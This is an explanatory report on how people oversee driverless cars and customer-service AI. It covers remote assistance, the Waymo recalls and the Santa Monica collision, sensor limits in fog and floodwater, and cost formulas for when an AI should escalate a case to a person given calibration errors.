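# Human oversight of self-driving vehicles and customer-service AI in unpredictable conditions

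## The systems and the ways a person can oversee them

Human oversight of an automated system means that people can check, guide, correct or stop software that otherwise acts by itself. Robotaxi companies run cars with nobody at the wheel and use remote staff, some of them abroad, to help when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed. Airlines, shops and phone companies use software to answer customers and have employees handle the cases it cannot settle. In both industries, the software encounters situations its designers did not foresee, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a customer whose refund claim fits none of the written policies. How much a person can do about such a case depends a good deal on when they see it.

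### Automated driving

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. It works in stages that repeat many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) collect readings, and sensing software uses them to build a model of the road that might include a cyclist and a parked van. Prediction software estimates where everything will be a few seconds from now, for example that the cyclist will probably carry on straight but may swing out around the van. Planning software compares the paths the car could take and picks one, and a controller follows it by steering, braking and accelerating. Some newer designs train a single neural network to do most of this. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that such a network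 still needs the same capabilities, even though they are implicit.

The stages can fail separately. In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled its robotaxis because they could drive at speed into freeway lanes closed for construction. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) quotes the two causes given in the recall notice. The first, "failing to recognize the construction zone", is a sensing problem. The second, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, is a planning problem, since the car may have detected the cones.

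Engineers grade driving automation with J3016, a standard from the professional body SAE International. The grades measure how much of the driving task a system performs on a sustained basis, as *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) explains. That task includes steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to events on the road. Emergency braking does not count because it acts only for a moment.

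| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns or brakes briefly, if anything | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over instantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | May look away, but takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and can stop by itself | Rides along, or is not there |
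| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Rides along, or is not there |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, however capable they feel to the driver, and they are the levels most people have encountered. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that around half of new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, up from less than 1% ten years earlier.

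Level 3 has gone badly so far. Mercedes-Benz was the first to sell it, in 2021, for dense motorway traffic in good weather at up to 95 km/h, and drivers had to be ready to take over with ten seconds' warning. The company dropped the feature from its latest model update in early 2026. The IEA attributes the wider retreat from Level 3 to the cost of the backup equipment and to rules that differ by country, although interest in China is still growing. Robotaxis, which are Level 4, avoid the handover because they have no driver, so any human help the software needs has to come from outside the car.

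A Level 4 system drives only on the roads, at the speeds and times, and in the weather it was designed for. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. The company sets these limits and can change them. In May 2026 Waymo reported a fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. On faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping. Waymo had no repair yet, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. These changes meant the cars would encounter less floodwater, but did not make them better at judging it. Every affected car had the changes by April 20, as NHTSA (2026) noted when it acknowledged the recall.

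When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. For example, a car with a failing sensor might pull into a parking lane and turn on its hazard lights. Brettin and colleagues stress that this condition is not necessarily safe, because a stopped car can still pose an unacceptable risk. A car that brakes without accounting for its surroundings has also not minimized risk. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, stopping this way could be unsafe.

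### Service AI

A service AI is a language-model system that talks to customers and can act on their behalf. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, so it can reply to questions nobody scripted. Older chatbots could only follow conversation paths that someone had written in advance.

Suppose a passenger writes to an airline that it canceled her flight and she wants her $640 back. The software around the AI model sends it her message, along with the airline's instructions and refund policy, her booking record and a list of tools, which are operations such as changing a seat or issuing a refund. The model produces either a reply to her or a structured request to use a tool, such as a request to refund a given amount on her booking. The model doesn't move the money itself. Ordinary software reads the request, can check it against fixed rules,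 such as whether the amount is under the limit and the booking is hers, and then carries it out or refuses. The software returns the result to the model as text, and the conversation continues.

The natural place for a human check is between the AI's request to use a tool and the execution of that request. This check doesn't cover everything, because a service AI can, without using a tool, promise the passenger money that she isn't owed under the policy.

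Service AI has no widely adopted equivalent of J3016. The closest equivalent to operating conditions is a list of topics and permissions. For example, an airline's service AI may be allowed to change seats and refund up to $500, but not to discuss injury claims. The closest equivalent to a minimal risk condition is to leave the disputed action undone and pass the case to a service worker, a person who handles customer conversations or supervises the service AI. This handoff is called escalation. The parallel is loose because a paused conversation doesn't block traffic, though the delay can still matter to a passenger already at the gate.

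### How much of this is running

Robotaxi fleets are small but growing fast. The IEA says the world's fleet more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities, most of them in China and the United States. Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. In November it recalled 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026) takes this to be the entire fleet in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

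Counts of where those cars run differ slightly. When Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities, probably because they grouped neighboring cities differently. By mid-November the count was 15 cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day, according to state filings cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

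*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that Waymo aims to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, and *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Based on the fleet size in the recall, Waymo would need about 3,500 more cars in six weeks to meet the interim goal, which looks unlikely.

Service AI is much harder to count than robotaxi rides, which companies in California must report to the state. Businesses that use a language model for customer chat don't report its use to anyone, so the available figures come from company announcements. The Swedish payments firm Klarna said in February 2024 that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the firm's customer-service chats. The figure is old, and Klarna had an incentive to publicize it, but it suggests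 that a single company's service AI can hold more conversations in a month than Waymo gives rides in California.

### Where a person can stand

The earliest point at which a person can oversee a system is before it acts, when they can still refuse the action. This is the plainest case of a human in the loop, where the system waits for a person's answer or approval before it takes a given step. For example, a driverless car that finds a truck parked across its lane can propose passing on the wrong side of the center line and stay stopped until a remote assistant agrees. A remote assistant is a person away from the vehicle who gives it information or advice while the automated driving system does the driving. Shi and colleagues include this kind of authorization in remote assistance. The airline can likewise require a service worker to approve every refund above $500, so the passenger's $640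 refund would wait in a queue until someone reviews it.

A person can also answer a system's questions without being able to veto its actions. Waymo says its remote assistants respond to specific requests from a car rather than watching it continuously, and that the driving software may use or reject their advice. A typical question is what an unfamiliar object is or what someone's hand signal means. Similarly, a customer-service AI might ask a worker whether a crew strike counts as the airline's fault, get a yes, and write to the passenger itself.

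A person who answers a car's questions remotely is "in the loop" if the car stands still until the answer arrives, but hardly so if it keeps moving and may discard the answer. Remote driving is a different job, in which the remote operator steers, brakes or accelerates over a data link. Waymo says its service does not rely on remote driving.

The company receives these requests constantly, though any one car makes them infrequently. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 1,750 a day. That is about 4 per 100 rides, but nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger, so the rate per mile is the better guide. That rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one stop every 200 miles.

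Approving and answering both depend on the software to alert a person. A human on the loop instead watches a system that acts by itself, and has to notice when to intervene. Anyone driving a Level 2 car is in this position, as is the "trained autonomous specialist" who, Paoletto reports, will sit in Waymo's cars while the company continues testing on freeways. Shi and colleagues also describe remote intervention, in which a distant operator overrides the system, for instance by ordering a safe stop, but never steers. In a contact center, a supervisor monitors many live conversations and steps in when, for example, the service AI has given a stranded family the same useless answer three times.

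Other people review a case only after it is over. On April 20, 2026, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings about six construction-zone events, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The meetings led to the June recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles according to NHTSA (2026). Similarly, an airline's reviewers might read two hundred of last week's chats, find that the service AI had wrongly told passengers that vouchers were their only option, and correct the text it works from. Someone would then have to find the passengers who had believed it.

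This kind of review is only as useful as the repair that follows, and Waymo's record on repairs is mixed. It quickly updated its software after a car followed a police officer's directions and then collided when something briefly obstructed the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. Waymo had less success with construction zones. It kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, but between October 1 and November 9 they were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents, according to Rivers's count from the recall documents. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA is also asking whether an update from late 2025 ever stopped the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the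 violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal.

Finally, somebody decides whether the service runs at all. That person doesn't need to see any particular car or chat, and the decision affects all of them. An airline manager can switch off only the refund tool and leave the service AI to answer questions about baggage, or take the AI offline and send every customer to a human. Regulators can also make this decision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, 2026, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in the rest of the country too, but continued its service on city streets.

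## Why unpredictable conditions call for a person, and when a person cannot help

Taking a whole fleet off the freeway is a blunt way to deal with conditions the software handles badly. On an ordinary day, the operator has remote assistants or service workers resolve hard cases one at a time. They can help when a truck is parked across the lane, but even a very good remote assistant can't react in time when a child runs into the road.

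### Weather and standing water

Fog impairs both cameras and lidar. Droplets scatter some of a distant car's light away from the camera and scatter daylight into it, so the car fades toward the gray of the fog. A lidar times the echoes of laser pulses, which must cross the fog twice. The power of the echo falls in proportion to e^(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α measures how thick the fog is. When α is 0.06 per meter, which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 m, fog removes almost 99% of the light in an echo from 36 m away. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulated fog this thick, and the lidar returned essentially nothing from beyond 36 m. Radar waves are about 4 mm long, at least a hundred times the width of a fog droplet, and pass through fog almost unaffected.

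The researchers also measured how much fog reduces the accuracy of a camera-based vehicle detector. They trained one copy on clear images and a separate copy on each thickness of fog. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and a detector scores higher for finding vehicles and lower for reporting ones that aren't there.

| Visibility | Detector trained on clear images | Detector trained on that fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
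| Clear | 0.692 | |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.647 |

In the thickest fog, the detector trained in clear conditions lost 61% of its score. Training on fog recovered most of that loss, while dehazing software recovered only a third to a half. This suggests that, at least for cameras, much of the problem is a lack of training on fog. Lidar has a harder limit because more training data can't recover echoes that never reach the sensor. Adding radar to a system with cameras and lidar raised its score in dense fog only slightly, from 0.655 to 0.663, though the simulated radar covered only the road ahead. All of these results come from simulations with vehicles but no pedestrians, and performance may be worse in real fog.

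Physical measurements suggest that bad weather degrades the sensors self-driving vehicles rely on. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, cites work in which lidar returned no points from beyond 20 m when visibility was 50 m. In controlled experiments with rain of 45 mm an hour, the distance at which lidar could recognize objects fell by about 30% and the number of usable points by 45%. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* reports that very heavy rain also clutters radar at short range. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* describes outdoor tests over several years in which water on the sensor's window or on the target often kept performance down after the weather had passed. A car on the road generally has no direct measurement of the water in either place.

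In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar-based car detectors on recordings from northern Michigan, where snowflakes made up as much as 28% of the laser points in a scan. Detection improved as the snowfall got heavier. The flakes did interfere, since filtering them out raised accuracy by an average of 6.7%. But this was outweighed by the greater number of laser points that happened to land on cars in the snowiest recordings, perhaps because settled snow makes a car bigger and less mirror-like. Yang and Bos also cite earlier work that found drops of up to 50% in heavy snow, but it pooled recordings from different sensors. A company that uses only the forecast to decide when its cars can drive will therefore keep some off the road that could cope and send out others that can't.

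Standing water is hard for self-driving cars to detect. In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) drove a car fitted with sensors up to flooded roads at five places around Brisbane. Their lidar often detected no reflection from the water. They then trained a camera-based water detector at one site. Its outline of the water had an 87% overlap with the real outline at that site and between 7% and 31% at the other four. The detector missed most of the water at moderate distances, where a car would still have room to stop. It also mistook shadows and patchy asphalt for water, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

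A remote assistant looks at images from the car's cameras, so if fog hides a cyclist from the car, the assistant can't see the cyclist either. A person can help more on flooded roads, where the water is often plainly visible in the images but the software misreads it. The assistant could correct the error if the car sent a request.

### People on foot

Prediction software extrapolates from the movement it has already tracked. This works fairly well for cars because they are heavy and mostly keep to their lanes, but a pedestrian can stop, turn around or start running within a single step. Someone waiting at the curb may be about to cross or waiting for a friend, and the software has to plan for both. If it always plans for a crossing, the car will hardly move on a busy street.

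When a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked van, the software has not seen her move and has nothing from which to predict her path. If she runs at 3 m/s and the car's path is 2 m from the edge of the van, she reaches it in about 0.7 seconds. A car at 17 mph travels 5 m in that time. Better prediction is of limited use over so short a time. It helps more if the car has already slowed down in case somebody is behind the van.

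Gestures are a different problem because the software may detect a hand perfectly and still fail to interpret the gesture. A raised palm can be an order to stop or a thank-you. A remote assistant can often tell which, and the car can usually wait for the answer. Crowds combine all these difficulties. People hide one another, and each person's path depends on what the others do, so one person stepping off the curb can lead five more to follow.

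### Customers

Customers are unpredictable in what they ask for and how they ask, which has little to do with reaction time. An airline passenger who writes "can you sort out Friday?" might want an earlier flight, a refund or a wheelchair. She might ask for a new flight, then decide she wants a refund after seeing the fare difference, by which time the software may already have canceled the old booking. An angry passenger may leave out the booking number and threaten to sue. Some cases fall outside every policy. If a fire alarm empties the security hall and people miss a flight that leaves on time, the refund rules may not settle whether they get anything.

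The τ-bench (tau-bench) family of tests covers part of this. Steel.dev's *τ-bench* describes a setup in which software plays a customer with a particular request, and the AI has to talk to that customer, use the company's tools and follow a policy manual. The original version covered a shop and an airline. Its designers had trouble writing a consistent rulebook, and real airlines' manuals are presumably no more consistent. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, part of a Princeton University leaderboard, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and policies that contradict each other.

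Scores are high on the second version, τ²-bench. Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* ranks the Chinese model GLM-5 first, with 89.7% of tasks completed on average across subject areas. On the phone-company tasks alone, the best score in LLM Reference's *tau-bench* is 95.3%, from June 2026. Scores are lower on the third version. As of June, LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* had results for only four models, and the best of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 72.9%. Newer models have come out since and probably do better.

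An average like that can hide a lot of inconsistency. The same airline might refund one passenger and refuse the next with an identical claim. The tests have a stricter measure, pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if the AI succeeds in all k repeated trials. If the AI succeeds at a task with probability p and the trials are independent, it succeeds in all k with probability p^k. An AI that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed in eight trials in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43), rising to about 68% if its success rate per trial were 95.3%.

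These figures assume that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the AI always solves nine-tenths of the tasks and never solves the rest. It still averages 90%, but its score for eight trials is also 90%. Real systems fall between these two cases, and where they fall matters for arranging human help. If the failures all involve group bookings, the airline can send every group booking to a service worker, but if they are random, nobody knows which conversations to send. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which drops the faulty tasks, therefore scores consistency and predictability separately from accuracy.

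None of these scores reveals much about anger, or about a customer who gives up halfway and posts a complaint instead.

### Two questions that decide whether asking works

A person can help on request only if the system detects the problem and there is time to call for help.

| System notices? | Time to ask? | Driverless car | Service AI | What can still help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | A truck is parked across the lane | A refund is above the AI's limit | A person, on request |
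| Yes | No | A child runs out | The gate closes in two minutes and the queue for a worker is ten | The system's own response |
| No | Yes | The car takes distant floodwater for dry road | The AI confidently gives the wrong refund rule | A person who is already watching, or a reviewer afterward |
| No | No | The car enters a closed freeway lane at speed | The AI cancels the wrong ticket, and the last seats sell at once | Limits that someone set in advance |

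Design can move a case from one row to another. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) uses the stray lidar echoes from fog, which most software discards as noise, to estimate several times a second how far the lidar can still detect things. In two recordings of heavy fog on real roads, the estimate was about 17 to 19 m. Such an estimate can alert a car's software to dangerously poor visibility, which it could not infer merely from detecting nothing ahead.

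The car can then gain time by slowing down. If it can detect an obstacle 18 m away, needs half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 27 mph or less. At walking pace, it could even wait for a remote assistant's answer before reaching the obstacle.

Time is usually less of a problem in customer service, where software can hold a refund for an hour and do no harm beyond annoying the passenger. Errors are harder to notice, because a service AI that misreads the refund policy writes as fluently as one that reads it correctly, and the passenger often doesn't know the policy either. With a driverless car, the error may be hard to notice and there may also be too little time for a person to step in.

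### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the most detailed account so far. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around its front and hurried across the street behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, traveling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight, after she had crossed most of its width from the left. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

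No remote assistant could have prevented this collision. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the assistant, who then takes 1.5 seconds to react, which is quick for someone who may have been looking at another screen, a car at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) travels about 14 m before it receives a response, and it still has to brake. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. With hard braking, at 7 m/s², that would take less than 4 m and about 0.7 seconds, which is less than half the 1.8 seconds needed for a remote response.

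The system detected the problem, so the case belongs in the table's second row, where only the car's own response counts. Afterward, the remote assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. Both actions were useful, and there was time for them.

According to Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph instead of 6. The company called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver". The difference is large because energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14. On the same assumption about braking, the car would have had to start braking about 0.3 seconds earlier than the human driver, which is a believable advantage for a computer.

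Critics object to the words "in the same situation". Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that a careful driver would have slowed down before the girl appeared. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he writes that a child stepping out from between stopped cars is a routine event at school dropoff. He told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver might also have taken a different route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

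Waymo's own research supports Koopman's central point. Koopman takes the model to be Waymo's NIEON, a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the danger. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all from Waymo, tested it in 2022 on 16 dangerous situations reconstructed from fatal crashes. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and the model driver prevented 10. But the researchers explain that, to isolate the emergency reaction, they had the model driver inherit everything the Waymo did before the danger arose, including its speed. This kind of comparison can show that Waymo brakes sooner than a person, but not whether a person would have been driving past a school queue at 17 mph.

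Driving a few miles an hour slower would have mattered. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 would have been enough to stop it completely from about 16 mph (the square root of 17² − 6²). The attentive human driver in Waymo's comparison, braking 0.3 seconds later, could have stopped in time from about 12 mph. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and they assume the girl appeared at the same distance. Still, a driver who passed the queue at 10 mph would probably have stopped in time, even with slower reflexes than the car's.

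The speed limit at the collision site was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone ended about 40 feet before it. *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, from the local site Santa Monica Next, argues that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier. That is plausible but unproven. At a steady 17 mph, the car would have left the zone only about two seconds before the impact. But it had just turned a corner from a stop sign, so it may have been going slower in the zone, and the NTSB doesn't give its speed there. In Waymo's favor, the police found that the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty, according to *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* in the Santa Monica Daily Press.

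Like Koopman, federal investigators at NHTSA are asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. Their inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), also covers how Waymo's cars keep to speed limits around schools. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model of a human driver that can represent how a driver anticipates a risk as well as how they react to one. Rerunning the Santa Monica case with that model would be more informative than the 14-mph figure.

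A person could have helped in Santa Monica, but only well before 8:30. The school's location and hours were known in advance, so somebody at Waymo had plenty of time to decide that its cars should drive very slowly past schools at drop-off time, or let passengers out a street away. That decision would have applied to every car in the fleet.

### Whether better models will make the person unnecessary

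Shi and colleagues call remote operation a "bridging technology", which implies that the need for it will pass. Good evidence supports this view. Detectors trained on fog recover most of the performance lost to fog, and service AI, once just an interesting demonstration, now passes around nine in ten of the τ²-bench tasks. Waymo reports 92% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on more than 50 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco up to December 2024. That is 48 fewer crashes, or about 4 instead of 52. Remote assistants had no part in most of that reduction, since the car's own system handles avoiding pedestrians.

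Better models should also reduce the number of questions people have to answer. A car that can recognize hand signals won't need help with them, and a customer-service AI that interprets the refund policy correctly every time won't need to pass refund cases to a person. It would be rash to claim that software will never be able to answer a particular kind of question.

Even as error rates fall, someone still has to find the remaining errors. At the 2.3 million conversations a month that Klarna once reported, an AI that is right 99% of the time still gets 23,000 wrong. Fixes also don't always work, even for well-defined problems. The rule about stopped school buses is one of the clearest in traffic law, yet NHTSA is still examining whether Waymo's fix for violations worked, in an inquiry that covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School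 Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Companies also tend to give improved systems harder work. Waymo opened in Denver, where it snows, once it thought its cars were ready, and an airline whose AI handles seat changes well will soon want it to handle missed connections.

Some of the work people do in these systems doesn't depend on skill. When two of an airline's policies contradict each other, as they do in some τ-bench tasks, a better model can spot and explain the contradiction, but it can't look up which policy the airline prefers, because nobody has decided. The airline can let the AI choose, and more airlines probably will, but then a manager has made that decision for thousands of passengers at once and will need a way to check the results.

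## How the system decides to ask for help

Most people who oversee these systems see only the cases the software sends them. If it sends too many, the company pays people to confirm decisions that were already right. Sending too few lets through mistakes that a person could have caught for a few dollars.

### What sets off a request

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as the airline's $500 limit on refunds, which applies however confident the model is. Some driverless cars follow similar rules. May Mobility, a self-driving company in Michigan, gives its cars a set of pre-approved driving behaviors, and its remote assistants suggest or approve plans that may go beyond them. The company described this in one of seven letters that self-driving firms sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, published in a collection that opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request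 for Information*.

A $200 refund is under the limit, so the system will ask for help only if it estimates that the model may be wrong. Software can get a confidence score by asking the model for a percentage, by reading the probabilities the model gave to the words it chose, or by running the same case ten times and counting how often the answers agree. None of these methods reliably catches a misread policy, because a model that misreads it once may well misread it all ten times. A car's sensing software might estimate a 55% chance that a figure in the road is a police officer and a 40% chance that it is a construction worker. Motional, a robotaxi company in Las Vegas, says in its letter that an uncertain car stops and proposes a plan, which an assistant approves or replaces.

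A separate monitor is a second program that checks the AI's work, for example by comparing each reply with the refund policy before the customer sees it. Suppose a customer-service AI gets 50 of 1,000 conversations wrong, and the monitor catches 80% of the errors but also flags 3% of the good replies. Service workers then review about 68 conversations, 40 of which contain errors, and the monitor misses the other 10 errors. If the AI improves and gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong, the same monitor catches 8 errors and raises about 30 false alarms. About four in five alarms are now false, so the workers have less reason to take each one seriously.

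Customers and passengers can also ask for a person. Tesla's remote staff connect to a car when either the car or a rider requests help, according to Tesla's letter. A help button lets riders report problems the software missed, such as a car waiting at the wrong entrance of a hospital. But people can report only the problems they notice, and a customer who has been wrongly told that she is owed a voucher has no reason to ask for help.

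### When asking is worth the cost

A short calculation shows when a request pays for itself. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong, q the chance that the person is wrong, C the cost of an error and h the cost of asking. If the system acts alone, it loses pC on average. If it asks, it pays h for certain and still loses qC on average, because the person sometimes gets the case wrong too. Asking is cheaper when

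pC > h + qC, or, dividing by C, p > q + h/C.

Suppose a service worker's review costs $4, workers are wrong 2% of the time, and a wrong refund costs the airline the full amount. For a $200 refund, the AI should ask for help if its chance of being wrong is above 2% + 4/200 = 4%. This threshold is 22% for a $20 refund and about 2.6% for the passenger's $640 refund. For refunds below roughly $4, the threshold exceeds 100%, so asking is never worth the cost.

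DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a version of this rule that assumes the person is never wrong (q = 0). Adding q matters because there is no point in asking a person who is wrong as often as the system, however easy it is to ask. The value of q should be the person's error rate on the cases that the system passes on, which are probably harder than average.

The same formula shows why an airline needs to measure its AI's error rate before setting a fixed limit. Solved for C, it becomes C > h/(p − q). If the AI is wrong on 2.8% of refunds, this comes to $500, so the airline's limit would be about right. If the AI is wrong on 10%, the limit should be $50.

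C is the hardest number to settle because someone has to decide whose losses count. An airline that counts only its own cash would treat a wrongly refused $640 as a saving. For the system to behave sensibly, the airline has to include the passenger's loss, or at least the cost of the complaint and any penalty.

For driverless cars, C can be large enough to push the threshold close to zero. If a wrong decision about how to pass a parked truck costs $50,000 on average, asking costs $1, and an assistant gets such cases wrong once in 5,000, the threshold is 0.022%, or about 1 in 4,500. A car with 99.9% confidence in its decision should still ask, because its 0.1% chance of error is above that threshold.

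According to Waymo's letter, its cars contact remote assistance in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. Asking early has little downside if the car can withdraw the request. Waymo therefore argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its system's performance. This argument is partly fair, but the company also withholds the number as a trade secret.

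Two things complicate the rule for cars. The disruption caused by asking for help varies, since a waiting car may block a lane and a surge of requests makes every car wait longer. It is also hard to check whether a system's estimate of a 1-in-4,500 risk is right, because a company would need tens of thousands of similar cases to distinguish it from a risk of 1 in 2,000. This is a good reason to use fixed rules for rare maneuvers where a mistake could do serious harm, and confidence scores only for common ones.

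### When the confidence score is wrong

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the refund decisions it rates as having a 3% chance of error, about 3% should be wrong.

Suppose the service AI reports a 3% chance of error on the $200 refund, but the true chance is 10%. Because 3% is below the 4% threshold, the AI doesn't ask for help, and the airline loses $20 on average. Asking would have cost an average of $8, which is $4 for the worker's time plus $4 from the worker's own 2% chance of error. The airline therefore loses an average of $12 more on each such refund, and it can't detect this from the AI's reports.

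A constant bias in an AI's confidence has the same effect as a wrong threshold. An AI that always underestimates its chance of error by seven percentage points won't ask about a $200 refund until the true chance passes 11%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction. Underconfidence adds to the cost because the system wastes people's time on cases it could have handled.

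A steady bias is also easy to correct once someone has measured it. The airline could have workers recheck 400 randomly chosen refunds for which the AI reported about a 3% chance of error. If 40 were wrong, the true error rate would be 10%, give or take three points, and the software could add seven points to the AI's later estimates.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found biases when they tested eight language models on predictions with known outcomes. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve an applicant, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. In the main runs, the prompt included a hint about accuracy, such as that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 had been approved. The researchers estimated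 the accuracy at which each model would ask for help half the time.

The accuracy at which models switched from usually asking for help to usually acting varied widely. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, it was 53%, so the model usually acted even when its prediction was little better than a coin toss. For GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, it was 91%. For two other models, the estimate was above 100%, which means they tended to ask even when the hint made them almost certain to be right. Neither size nor design predicted which models would ask more.

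The researchers then removed the hint and used how often each model asked for help to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some toxic comments, so no single correction could fix both errors. An airline with a model like this would have to measure its calibration separately for refunds, rebookings and baggage claims.

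Better instructions helped. In the next test, the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, so a model should ask whenever its accuracy was below 75%. The figures show how often two models chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

| What the model was given | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The accuracy hint | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The hint and the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
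| The hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| All three | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked even better. After learning to compare the costs step by step in writing, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, even on the film predictions, which were not in its training. But when the researchers removed the accuracy hint, its score fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan decisions, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as asking. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it used a made-up accuracy figure, typically 75% to 85%.

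A model can easily learn the rule for when to ask, but estimating p is harder. A company's record of checked cases is probably a better source for p than the model's own estimate. The models in this experiment are smaller and older than the best ones available now, and every task had only two possible answers, so the numbers will soon be out of date. An airline that switches models will probably have to measure everything again.

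### Three ways to choose the cases

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern-recognition machines that could decline to classify an unclear input. In this approach, now called selective prediction, the system ranks cases by confidence, handles those above a cutoff and declines the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

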